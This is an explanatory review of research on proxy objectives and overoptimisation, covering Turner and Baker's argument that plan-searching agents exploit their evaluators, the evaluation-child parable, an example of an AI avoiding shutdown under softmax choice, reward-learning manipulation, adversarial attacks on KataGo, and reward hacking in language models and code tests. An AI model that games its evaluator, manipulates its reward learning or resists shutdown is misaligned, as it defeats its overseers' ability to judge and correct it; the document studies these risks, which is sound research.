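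The theorems also assume that the attainability of outcomes is independent of how much people value them. That is doubtful, because people build roads, hospitals and power stations to make good outcomes easier to reach. The bound covers only objectives that score outcomes. If the designer could score actions too, a very short objective could reward the agent for staying switched off, which is safe but useless.

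Finally, the bound is only a minimum, so a proxy can contain 4 million bits about the true rewards and still be unsafe if they are the wrong bits.

### A single wrong score can be enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker result without assuming independent rewards. It assumes that training guarantees an upper limit on the share of world states that an agent values differently from people. It calls a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it always drives human value to its minimum. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can stay within the limit even if the limit allows only one such state.

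Their example is an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, so an agent could agree with people about more than 99.9999 per cent of them and still cause the crash.

If people consider many states perfect, a proxy must misjudge more states to be catastrophic. It must misjudge every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one. If a tenth of all states were perfect, the proxy would have to be wrong about more than a tenth of all states. This version of the theorem requires at least three different levels of human value.

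Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. A restaurant agent might value the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gave too much weight to the number of meals, it could buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. A safe objective must therefore specify the trade-offs as well as list what matters.

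These theorems prove that bad proxies exist but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies in their proofs are often unnatural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* bounds the average result, which is a stronger claim, but it needs much stronger assumptions.

### Some pressure can be better than none

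The information bound applies to an agent that understands its environment perfectly and maximises the proxy exactly. Marklund and colleagues also study a weaker agent, which chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

$$\lambda\, E_P[\hat r] - D(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

$P_0$ gives equal probability to the policies that look best before anyone has any information. $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. When $\lambda = 0$, the agent picks one of those policies at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, it gives the proxy more weight.

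Their *Goldilocks' law* holds if some of those policies may really be better than others. In that case, however few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy that needs no more bits than that and a positive $\lambda$ at which the agent does better than $V_0$.

The proof uses a proxy that is almost entirely noise. The proxy is the true reward multiplied by a small number $\eta$, plus independent random errors that average zero. Shrinking $\eta$ makes the proxy as uninformative as the designer likes. When $\lambda$ first rises above zero, the errors are as likely to push the agent towards good policies as bad ones, so their effects cancel on average and leave only the small contribution from the true reward. Expected true value therefore starts to rise at a rate of $\eta$ times the average variance of true value among the policies in $P_0$.

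The improvement can be extremely small. Suppose two policies look equally good, but one is worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The variance is 0.01, so the rate is 0.001, and raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 increases the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.5001.

The law also applies only to some proxies. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, and the one in the proof has errors unrelated to quality, but with Wahi's evaluator B even a second draw made the result worse. The law does not specify which value of $\lambda$ a designer should use.

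### Learning preferences along the way

Much of this information is needed because the designer has to fix the objective before anyone knows what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent keep updating the proxy instead. The agent could get comments from the designer on what it does, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn about people's preferences from the environment.

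The toy problem shows how much this could save. Once the lottery has picked a group, the designer needs only one safe outcome from that group and can ignore the other 999,999 groups. If the agent proposes outcomes at random from the group and the designer answers yes or no, finding a safe one takes about 1,000 questions on average, whereas planning ahead required 4 million bits for only an even chance of safety. The saving depends on the agent asking before it acts and the designer answering correctly.

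In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute, Van Roy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested online learning of preferences. They updated a language model with 9 billion parameters and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. The language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A set of 100 small neural networks predicted which response in each pair people would prefer, and the system requested a comparison of the pair on which those predictions varied most. One such pair answered "positive" and "neutral" to a question about a sentence's tone. The system would have avoided a pair that gave the same answer in different words.

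With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched one that had learned from 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. Asghari and colleagues project that a million online comparisons would match a billion collected in advance, but they get that thousandfold gain by extending two fitted curves far beyond the data. Aouad and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this method, because the theorem assumes the developer chooses which pairs to compare without any information about their rewards.

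A simulator, which was a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, provided the comparisons and then judged the final responses. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a system can learn a given set of preferences, not whether those preferences match what people would want on reflection. Even a thousandfold saving would only reduce a requirement of 4 trillion bits to 4 billion.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution. It models alignment as a conversation in which agents exchange messages until they probably agree, to within a small error, about a set of tasks. They can always reach agreement, but the communication required can grow exponentially. This happens even to agents with unlimited computing power if the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the length of the input, as it does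 with text. A designer who only needs agreement about the situations that actually arise may need much less communication.

An agent that learns its objective while optimising it can also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent may deliberately manipulate the learning process or refuse to learn. For example, an assistant that could satisfy its user in a hard way or an easy way might ask leading questions until the user chose the easy one.

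Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that limit an agent's influence over the reward function it learns. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. It is *uninfluenceable* if it learns by discovering facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal the right reward function but can't change it. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. A process that learns from people's answers doesn't automatically have either property, because an agent that chooses what to show people can affect what they say, and a plan can win their approval by looking better than it is.

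## Searching over plans that can fool their evaluator

A wide search finds most of the errors discussed so far by accident. But a plan can also contain steps that mislead its evaluator, and an agent that aims at a high score has a reason to look for such plans. In 2022 Alex Turner and Garrett Baker used this point to argue against a family of AI designs. Turner restated the argument in a sequel because he thought many readers had misunderstood it.

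The argument begins with the claim that, for any evaluator people can build, a rich space of plans contains some that would fool it. Turner and Baker call these *adversarial inputs*, meaning options that score highly because they exploit a flaw in the evaluator. An agent that aims for a high evaluation will search for them. If designers fix the flaws they know about, the agent will search for ones they missed.

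### An AI for making diamonds

Suppose designers want an AI to produce as many diamonds as possible. They build an *actor*, which proposes plans, and an *evaluator*, which predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield. They must then make the evaluator good enough and train the actor to propose plans that the evaluator rates highly.

Turner and Baker object that an actor trained perfectly in this way aims at high ratings rather than diamonds. The difference isn't visible in the actor's behavior as long as making diamonds is the easiest way to get a high rating. But a plan that earns an enormous rating without producing any diamonds also serves the actor's aim very well.

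Turner compares this with two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. Their goals differ slightly, but he expects both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He does not expect this of an AI that aims at high estimates of diamond production. He thinks an estimate is not even a close proxy for a diamond, so the AI's goal was never nearly right.

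The claim concerns only what a trained agent aims at, not the reward it receives during training. A developer might reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond, and the agent might come to want diamonds, reward or something else. The claim also doesn't depend on physical tampering, because the evaluator doesn't have to exist. An agent could aim at plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly after long thought. Nobody can tamper with Einstein now, but the agent would still be looking for plans that would have fooled him.

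The claim also doesn't apply to everyone who rates plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using the ratings to get a fun day. If his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, a plan that tricked him into an absurdly high rating would achieve that goal.

### The two children

Turner and Baker explain the difference with a parable. A mother wants her son, who has been misbehaving at school, to take his education seriously. She can choose between two changes to his mind. *Value-child* would care about working hard and behaving well. *Evaluation-child* would care about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother that rates each plan separately for work and behaviour, and he picks the plan with the highest total.

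At first both children study and behave, and the mother relaxes. Then evaluation-child gets a little smarter and learns that she has a crush on his gym teacher. He also learns that, without realising it, she rates plans more highly if they involve the teacher. So he works slightly less and spends more time near the teacher.

When evaluation-child becomes much smarter, he works out how his mother's judgement works and finds flaws in it. Perhaps his model of her normally rates plans 8 or 9, but rates a plan 10 million if it involves drawing certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees to the left. He cares only about the rating, so he carries out that plan.

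Value-child also becomes much smarter, but he has no reason to look for such symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work. Turner and Baker argue that he isn't searching for ways to exploit the standard by which he chooses. They grant that he may still go wrong in other ways, and that a superintelligent being with slightly bad values could do great harm.

### Objectives and the plans that defeat them

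Turner and Baker extend the argument to brute-force plan search. They list three ways of scoring plans for diamond production and describe how a plan might defeat each one.

| How the AI scores a plan | How a plan could get a high score without many lasting diamonds |
|---|---|
| People with enhanced abilities spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds the plan will produce in the next century | The sequence of actions impairs the judges' thinking, so they stop early and write down a huge number |
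| A model predicts the world 100 years later, and a formula counts the diamond crystals in it | The plan makes diamonds exist briefly on the right date, exploits an error in the model, or produces something that the formula wrongly counts |
| The AI has a human-like concept of a diamond, and the score is how strongly the predicted future activates it | The plan produces objects that activate the concept more strongly than real diamonds do |

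The computer scientist Wei Dai disputes the first row. If he were one of the judges, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI assistants without looking at the plan. If he still couldn't evaluate it safely, he would return an error. Turner replies that this works only if the whole procedure gives a sound answer for every possible plan. Not reading the plan prevents the simplest attack, in which reading it harms the judge, but it's unclear whether the judge can recognise when reading has become safe.

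Turner and Baker see the same problem with adding an alarm that gives the lowest possible score to suspicious plans, such as one that begins by programming another AI, because the alarm becomes part of the evaluator.

Simpler goals don't obviously help. Turner and Baker consider evaluators for petting dogs, planting flowers and moving a strawberry, and expect a superintelligent actor to exploit all of them if it can search over a large set of real-world plans. They infer that the difficulty comes from the actor-evaluator design rather than the complexity of human values.

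Turner adds that the judge usually sees one plan at a time and doesn't know how the others scored. A judge asked how kind it is to help at a soup kitchen might answer 20, or might wonder whether far kinder plans exist and answer 0.1. Even an honest judge will therefore score inconsistently, and a wide search will favour the plans that the judge happened to score generously.

This danger depends on a rich set of options. Turner expects little trouble from adversarial inputs if an agent chooses among a few simple actions and people rate each one. But if an action can be a three-paragraph text, he expects a smart agent to find seriously deceptive ones. With 200 tokens per paragraph and the vocabulary assumed earlier, there are about $10^{2,819}$ possible three-paragraph texts.

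Turner accepts that a safe evaluator is possible in theory, because some mathematical functions give their highest score to a plan people would really want. But he denies that anyone will find such a function. His first premise is therefore a judgement about what people can build, and he supports it with examples instead of a proof.

### Parts that work against each other

Turner also has an objection that would apply even if the evaluator were never fooled. It rests on the *non-adversarial principle*, which holds that designers shouldn't build a computation that is trying to hurt them and then try to contain it. When an actor tries to trick an evaluator that tries not to be tricked, the two parts work against each other, like a toaster with one element that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it. At best this wastes computing power, and at worst the actor fools the evaluator.

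He thinks argmax over all plans has this fault even when there is no separate actor. If he chose his own plans that way, he would have to consider the most manipulative ideas that could occur to him and avoid overrating any of them. It would be wiser never to think about most of them.

### Why fooling an evaluator should be dangerous

One early commenter accepted that a plan could fool the agent's own evaluator, but didn't see what this had to do with dangerous actions or with how open-ended the agent's task is. The evaluation-child example supports this objection, because a child who draws symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head is useless but harmless.

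Turner replied that open-ended tasks give a plan more ways to mislead. It is probably far harder to manipulate a judge through a position in a computer game than through a real-world plan, which can exploit the judge's insecurities and desires. This explains why the evaluator is more likely to be wrong, but not why the resulting plan would do harm.

A note to the original essay gives a better answer. Suppose evaluation-child finds that he could build a superintelligent AI from the school's computers and program it to win his mother over. When he evaluates this plan, his model of her also simulates the AI's arguments, which persuade the simulated mother to give the plan an enormous rating. To carry out the plan, he must actually build the AI.

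Turner and Baker argue that such plans could greatly outnumber plans in which the child does the persuading himself. The agent described earlier has 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps. If direct persuasion requires 15 particular actions, the other five steps can be anything, so $10^5$ plans include direct persuasion. If building the AI requires only 12, $10^8$ plans include that. An agent that picked at random among the top-rated plans would be 1,000 times as likely to build the AI as to persuade directly.

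The conclusion follows only if building the AI takes fewer steps than persuading the mother directly, and if the model of her is detailed enough for an imagined argument to persuade it. Neither condition is obviously true. The example shows that fooling an internal evaluator can lead to catastrophe, but many adversarial inputs may be as pointless as the symbols on the blackboard.

### Objectives with nothing to fool

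Someone pointed out to Turner that argmax can be safe. An evaluator could give a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. The agent would then carry out that plan, however many others it considered.

Turner agreed and narrowed his claim. He now says that nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that searches over real-world plans and picks one that does what its designers wanted but that they could not have specified themselves. A whitelist of approved plans contains no general rule for a plan to exploit, but it helps only people who already know what they want the agent to do.

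The narrower claim is much easier to defend. Because Turner restricts it to plans in the real world, it leaves out a useful middle case, in which people can't find a solution but can check one completely, as with formal mathematical proofs. Checking a proof doesn't require predicting what will happen after someone acts on it. To judge a plan for picking five flowers or making ten diamonds, the evaluator has to predict or observe the consequences, and the plan can interfere with both.

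### Grant-makers who expect hostile proposals

Dai also compares the AI designer to a charitable funder. Funders read many proposals, some from applicants who are trying to manipulate them, and pick the ones they rate highest. People recognise this danger and try to make the evaluation harder to exploit, rather than concluding that grant-making is doomed.

Turner accepts that funders should do this, because the world already contains people who want money and status. But someone who could design a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who care only about the funder's ratings, especially if they would eventually be clever enough to write out the funder's decision procedure as a computer program.

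Dai's comparison shows that an evaluator can still be useful when somebody tries to exploit it, but it is less reassuring about a very strong search. A funder compares perhaps thousands of proposals, written by people about as able as the reviewers, and can drop an applicant who turns out to be dishonest. The small planning problem above already has $10^{20}$ plans, and the actor may need to fool the evaluator only once.

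His point about value-child is stronger. Many people have adopted disastrous religions and ideologies while honestly looking for answers to hard questions, so dangerous ideas seem common enough for even a limited search to find them. An AI as capable as a whole human society might have to search as much as that society does, and would come across at least as many. Turner replied that deliberate manipulation by others explains most such cases, but said the example of religions had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

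Turner also accepted an example from another reader, in which value-child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would stop him being distracted in class, and asks a friend to operate, which kills him. Value-child has overestimated a plan, just as evaluation-child did. Turner answers that value-child would have wanted to avoid this mistake, while evaluation-child would have welcomed an error that raised his rating. That should make such errors rarer, but neither Turner nor his critics estimate by how much.

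### Choosing by softmax

Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, rejects the assumption that capable AI would use argmax at all. Predictions about the distant future are very uncertain, so an agent that always picks the highest estimate is mostly selecting noise, as in the optimizer's curse. He expects practical planners to use something closer to *softmax*, which picks each option $a$ with probability

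$$P(a) = \frac{e^{U(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{U(b)/T}}.$$

$U(a)$ is the estimated value of option $a$. The *temperature* $T$ controls how random the choice is. At a very high temperature all options are almost equally likely, and as $T$ goes to zero softmax approaches argmax.

Dai replies that this changes little when one estimate is far above the others. Suppose an AI with a flawed objective is deciding whether to obey an order to shut down. If it estimates that continuing is worth vastly more than shutting down, softmax will almost certainly choose to continue. With two options, softmax chooses the higher-valued one 73 per cent of the time if its estimate exceeds the other by one temperature unit, and 99.995 per cent of the time if it exceeds it by ten.

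A large number of ordinary options offers some protection, because together they can outweigh a single exploit. With $10^{20}$ equally rated plans and one exploit, the exploit must lead by about 46 times the temperature to have an even chance of being chosen. But exploits can have enormous leads. If ordinary plans score about 9 and the exploit scores 10 million, keeping its chance down to one half requires a temperature of about 217,000. At that temperature, a plan that scores 9 is less than a thousandth of a per cent more likely to be chosen than one that scores 8, so the agent picks among ordinary plans almost at random.

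Cannell answers that if an AI has a flawed objective, its designers have already failed. He also expects small mistakes in an objective to matter less as plans reach further ahead. When values in the distant future are too uncertain to compare, a good planner, whatever its objective, falls back on *empowerment*, keeping as much influence over the future as it can. Cannell considers this good news for alignment, but Dai said he did not understand why. An agent trying to keep its influence also has a reason to avoid being shut down, so convergence on empowerment would not by itself answer Dai's example.

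### Does the conflict disappear if the AI wants diamonds?

Turner's alternative is to train an AI that cares about diamonds directly, as value-child cares about hard work. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this only makes the conflict harder to see. In Turner's design the AI pursues diamonds as it understands them, and in the actor design it pursues diamonds as the evaluator understands them. Either understanding can differ from what the programmer means by diamonds. If the AI finds an unusual way to make what it considers diamonds, it thinks the idea is brilliant, but the programmer considers it a loophole.

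Byrnes suspects that Turner really objects to simple evaluators that are never updated and don't account for whether a plan seems shady. An evaluator could instead compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and take a weighted average of their grades. It would then keep working even if a few patterns were wrong. Turner had attributed this kind of tolerance to AIs without evaluators.

After a discussion, Turner attributed the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added a note that his argument applies only when the evaluator's output is the main or only thing the agent optimises. This resolves the objection about clever evaluators, since an agent may use one without aiming at its output. The loophole remains, because it depends on what the AI means by a diamond.

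Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, uses the parable to make the same point. He asks how the mother produced value-child, when she might instead have produced "almost-value-child", who values difficult work and so enrols in ever harder courses and gets ever worse marks. Similarly, a trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards an AI for it may create an AI that wants pictures of diamonds. Rewarding the AI for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks may lead to a universe full of clear quartz.

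Turner replies that values don't need to be perfect to work well. If some quirk took over all his decisions whenever he saw one particular QR code and otherwise did nothing, his life would probably turn out much the same. Many people also love their mothers without sharing an exact definition of what that means. Errors matter more when people maximise an evaluator's score, because one badly overrated plan can decide the result. Shah agrees that a value can survive losing one of its parts, but he worries that training could instead instil a value aimed at the wrong thing, which the AI would then pursue with all its ability.

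Charles Foster, who defends Turner's position, argues that to get diamonds from an actor, designers must both make it aim for a high evaluation and build an evaluator that it can't exploit. To get diamonds from an AI that values them, they only have to instil that value. The AI will then use its intelligence to avoid being fooled about diamonds, whereas an actor will use its intelligence to avoid being fooled about its ratings, which doesn't help produce diamonds.

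Shah accepts the count but doesn't think it settles the matter. He argues that both requirements come from the same problem: people can't accurately judge what an AI is doing. Trainers who can't judge plans accurately will reward the wrong ones and instil the wrong values, whereas the ability to judge them would already give trainers an evaluator that is hard to exploit. He challenges Turner's side to describe a way for an actor to fail that has no counterpart in an AI with values of its own.

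He acknowledges a gap in this reasoning. Judgements that are 80 per cent reliable might be good enough for instilling a value, while an evaluator facing a determined actor might need to be more than 99 per cent reliable. If so, Turner's design would be considerably easier, because nothing intelligent would be searching for more of the trainer's occasional mistakes. Neither side has evidence about the real numbers. By the end Foster still found Turner's design more promising, but agreed that this wasn't obvious. Shah said he might even prefer an actor for tasks where people haven't yet worked out what they want, because its evaluator can reflect on that during the work.

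### Can the evaluator grow with the agent?

Turner and Baker also consider making the actor and the evaluator more intelligent together, so that the evaluator always stays ahead, in the hope that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. They argue that judging is no longer easier when the actor knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to exploit it. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that people won't train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent confident that they won't even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the actor.

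The research organisation FAR.AI reached a similar view from experiments. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes training an opponent against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97 per cent of games against a superhuman version. KataGo was harder to beat when it searched further ahead, but the attack still worked when KataGo ran 10 million simulations, far more than it needs for superhuman play.

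This is good evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still have weaknesses that an opponent trained with much less compute can find. Go should also have been a favourable case for robustness, since Go programs are built to resist an opponent. However, KataGo was choosing moves, not judging proposals, and results from one game are weak evidence about evaluators in general.

FAR.AI applies the finding to alignment methods in which one AI helps to train or check another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk that the main system will exploit its helper as high when training maximises the helper's score, as with a learned reward model. It rates the risk as low to medium when a system is trained to imitate human examples, or when the helper only inspects the finished system. These ratings are subjective, and they cover more than Turner's argument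 does, because training that maximises a helper's score can find the helper's flaws even if the trained system has no aim of its own.

In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20 per cent chance that this problem would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45 per cent chance that it would be solved only afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that it would never be solved. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so a system that attackers could cheat out of a tenth of its resources would still meet that standard.

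Shah thinks Turner underestimates what an evaluator could do. It could examine all the reasoning behind a plan, or even the AI's entire training history, instead of only the finished proposal. It could also refuse any plan that makes the actor more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match. Foster replies that giving a high score to plans that improve the evaluator isn't enough. The evaluator must score at least one of them above every plan that would trick it, or the actor will choose a plan that tricks it instead.

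AIs that supervise other AIs may eventually have to judge plans more complex and dangerous than any their developers can safely train them on, so some critics doubt that they would judge those plans well. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks why the planning AI would learn to invent such plans if the supervisor can't learn to assess them. This is a fair objection to assuming that only the planner will improve, but equal improvement may still not be enough, because the planner has to find only one plan that the supervisor misjudges.

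### Do powerful systems need to withstand attack?

A participant on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, questioned the need for such robustness. A public chatbot must withstand attack because some users try to break it. But if a powerful AI is trying to break its own safety properties, they argued, its designers have already made a serious mistake that stronger defences will not correct.

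Ordinary planning can produce plans that fool the evaluator, even if no part of the agent is hostile. Consider an agent in which one neural network suggests actions, another predicts their results, and a third, the value network, rates those results. A tree search combines them and picks the action with the best predicted rating. If the value network greatly overrates some strange outcome, the search will favour actions that are predicted to lead to it.

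A critic replied that an agent needn't use its planner this way. The two argued about "liemonds", imaginary fakes that the value network can't tell from diamonds and that are much easier to make in bulk. According to the critic, an agent that had earned its rewards with real diamonds would have learned to do things that lead to diamonds, such as studying geology or visiting jewellers. Making liemonds would take different steps, which the agent has no reason to explore. It would use its planner to find ways to get diamonds rather than to maximize its value network's output.

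The defender thought that a sufficiently intelligent planner would think of liemonds anyway. People have comparable ideas, as when someone who cares about saving lives decides to have people's heads frozen so that computers may one day run their minds, although neither evolution nor ordinary experience ever rewarded anything like it.

Both accepted that the tree-search agent, as described, optimises the output of its value network. Turner's argument therefore applies to it, and a stronger search would exploit errors in that network. They still disagreed about whether the argument applies to agents that learn for themselves what to think about and when to plan, because that depends on what training leads such agents to aim at, and neither had evidence about that.

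## What experiments show as search gets stronger

An experimenter testing whether stronger search leads to worse outcomes needs two scores for every option, one from the proxy that guides the search and one from a better measure that the search never uses. People use proxies mainly where true value is hard to measure, so most experiments use a stand-in for true value, and their results are reliable only to the extent that the stand-in tracks it.

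### One reward model imitating another

Later studies have mostly copied a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who studied how true quality changes as a language model is pushed harder towards a high reward-model score. Paying people to judge that many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

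The average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Simple formulas fitted the gold curves well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The number $\alpha$ mostly determines how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after examining searches of up to 1,000 draws. They then tested it on searches of up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores accurately.

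The formulas also give the size of the fall in the gold score after its peak. For best-of-n, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak is at 32 draws (2.5 nats), the score has lost 17 per cent of its gain by 400 draws (5 nats) and all of it by 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the score declines more slowly relative to its peak. It keeps 92 per cent of its best gain at twice the peak's divergence and 61 per cent at four times, and loses all of it at about 7.4 times.

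So the fall is gradual, at least for best-of-n. In this example, someone who took ten times too many draws would still get most of the benefit.

Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy and only $\beta$ shrank, so a larger proxy mainly reduced the damage from overoptimisation. More training data also helped, as Aouad and colleagues later measured in more detail. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing. Training once on 8,000 comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

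The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. These results are mildly reassuring about more capable models, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also say that neither model was capable enough to manipulate its evaluator deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

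Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

### The answers to a single riddle

The process is more erratic than averages suggest. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy had 12 million parameters.

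| Draws | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search chose the right answer, a sponge, at 10 draws, but by 30 draws it had replaced it with an answer that makes no sense.

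The last row shows a weakness in the experiment's design. The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so by its standard the widest search found the best answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't detect errors in the gold model. It also can't detect errors that the gold model and the proxy share, which seem likely when one neural network learns from another of the same kind. The true damage could therefore be larger than the gold score indicates.

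### Small worlds with a known true reward

Simulated decision problems avoid this weakness because the experimenter chooses the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues used mazes on a grid, walks along a cliff edge, branching trees, and problems in which each action leads to other states at random. In each one they drew two random reward functions, treated the first as the true reward, and mixed in more and more of the second to make a series of proxies. They varied the optimisation pressure from almost none to almost exact maximisation.

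Karwowski and colleagues found this rise and fall in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. In the other four-fifths, maximising the proxy as hard as possible never undid an earlier gain. The falls were also small on average. In follow-up tests, mostly on the random problems, the average fall across all runs was under 3 per cent of the distance between the worst possible policy and the best.

In these tests, the number of states had no statistically significant effect on the size of the fall, although adding states greatly increases the number of options. With two actions, a problem with 8 states has 256 policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and a problem with 64 states has about $10^{19}$. The distance between the proxy and the true reward mattered more. The further apart they were, the larger the fall tended to be and the earlier it began.

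The 19.3 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because designers don't choose rewards at random. Nobody knows, also, how the distance between a real proxy and the true objective compares with the distances in this sample.

### Four things that more draws can do

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain why true value falls with one proxy and not with another. They rank all the answers a model might give by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and look at how average true value changes along the ranking. Drawing more answers moves the winner up the ranking, since the best of $n$ draws has an average rank of $n/(n+1)$. Whether true value rises or falls with more draws therefore depends on whether answers further up the ranking are better or worse on average.

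If true value has at most one peak or dip along the ranking, it can follow four patterns. The table gives an example of each, with true value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| True value along the proxy ranking | Effect of more draws | 1 draw | 12 draws | 156 draws | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises all the way | Steady gain | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Rises, then falls near the top | Rise, then fall | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0 |
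| Falls all the way | Immediate decline | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Falls, then rises near the top | Decline, then recovery | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1 |

The second row is an example from Khalaf and colleagues, in which true value at rank $u$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. It peaks at a rank of 0.92, so true value rises with the proxy across the lowest 92 per cent of answers and falls across the rest. With 12 draws, true value more than triples, but at 156 draws the whole gain has gone. The fourth row turns this curve upside down, a case Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". A developer who tried only a few draws would see true value fall and wrongly conclude that the proxy was useless.

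According to Khalaf and colleagues, the slope of true value at the bottom of the ranking determines whether stronger search initially improves or worsens the result, and the slope at the top determines its eventual effect. The slope at the top is more useful to know, because a wide enough search ends up among the top ranks. The rule can fail for the slope at the bottom. For example, if true value is proportional to $\sqrt{u}\,(1-u)$, it rises over the bottom third of the ranking and then falls, yet even the second draw makes the result worse.

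Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If true value rises, falls and rises again along the ranking, the true value of the chosen option can do the same as the search widens. This happened with the evaluator that overrated one option in 1,000.

Khalaf and colleagues also looked for these patterns in language models. In one test they took 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5 to 20 per cent. True reward rose and then fell within 1,000 draws. Because they had introduced the flaw themselves, this result confirms the mathematics but is little evidence of how common such flaws are.

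Their other test used ordinary trained proxies, with 12,600 answers to each prompt. A reward model trained on human preferences stood in for true value. The proxies had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 of that model's choices, in some cases with a quarter of them corrupted. With some of these proxies, the reward model's score for the selected answer also rose and then fell as search got stronger, although the proxies weren't designed to produce this pattern.

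### When programs do the grading

Test suites and other programs can grade far more candidates than people can, which makes very wide searches practical. The search for transaction schedules that Oved and colleagues examined is the clearest failure so far, because almost all of its advantage came from exploits.

Many test suites only pass or fail a program, and a coding system can keep sampling until something passes. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the programs a model writes for some task are correct, and a fraction $q$ are wrong but pass anyway. If correct programs always pass, the first program to pass is correct with probability

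$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. On an easy task, with $p$ at 40 per cent and $q$ at 3 per cent, 93 per cent of the accepted programs are correct. On a hard task, with $p$ at 1 per cent and $q$ still at 3 per cent, only 25 per cent of the accepted programs are correct.

| Attempts allowed on the hard task | Correct program | Wrong program that passed | Nothing passed |
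|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| 10 | 8% | 25% | 66% |
| 100 | 25% | 74% | 2% |

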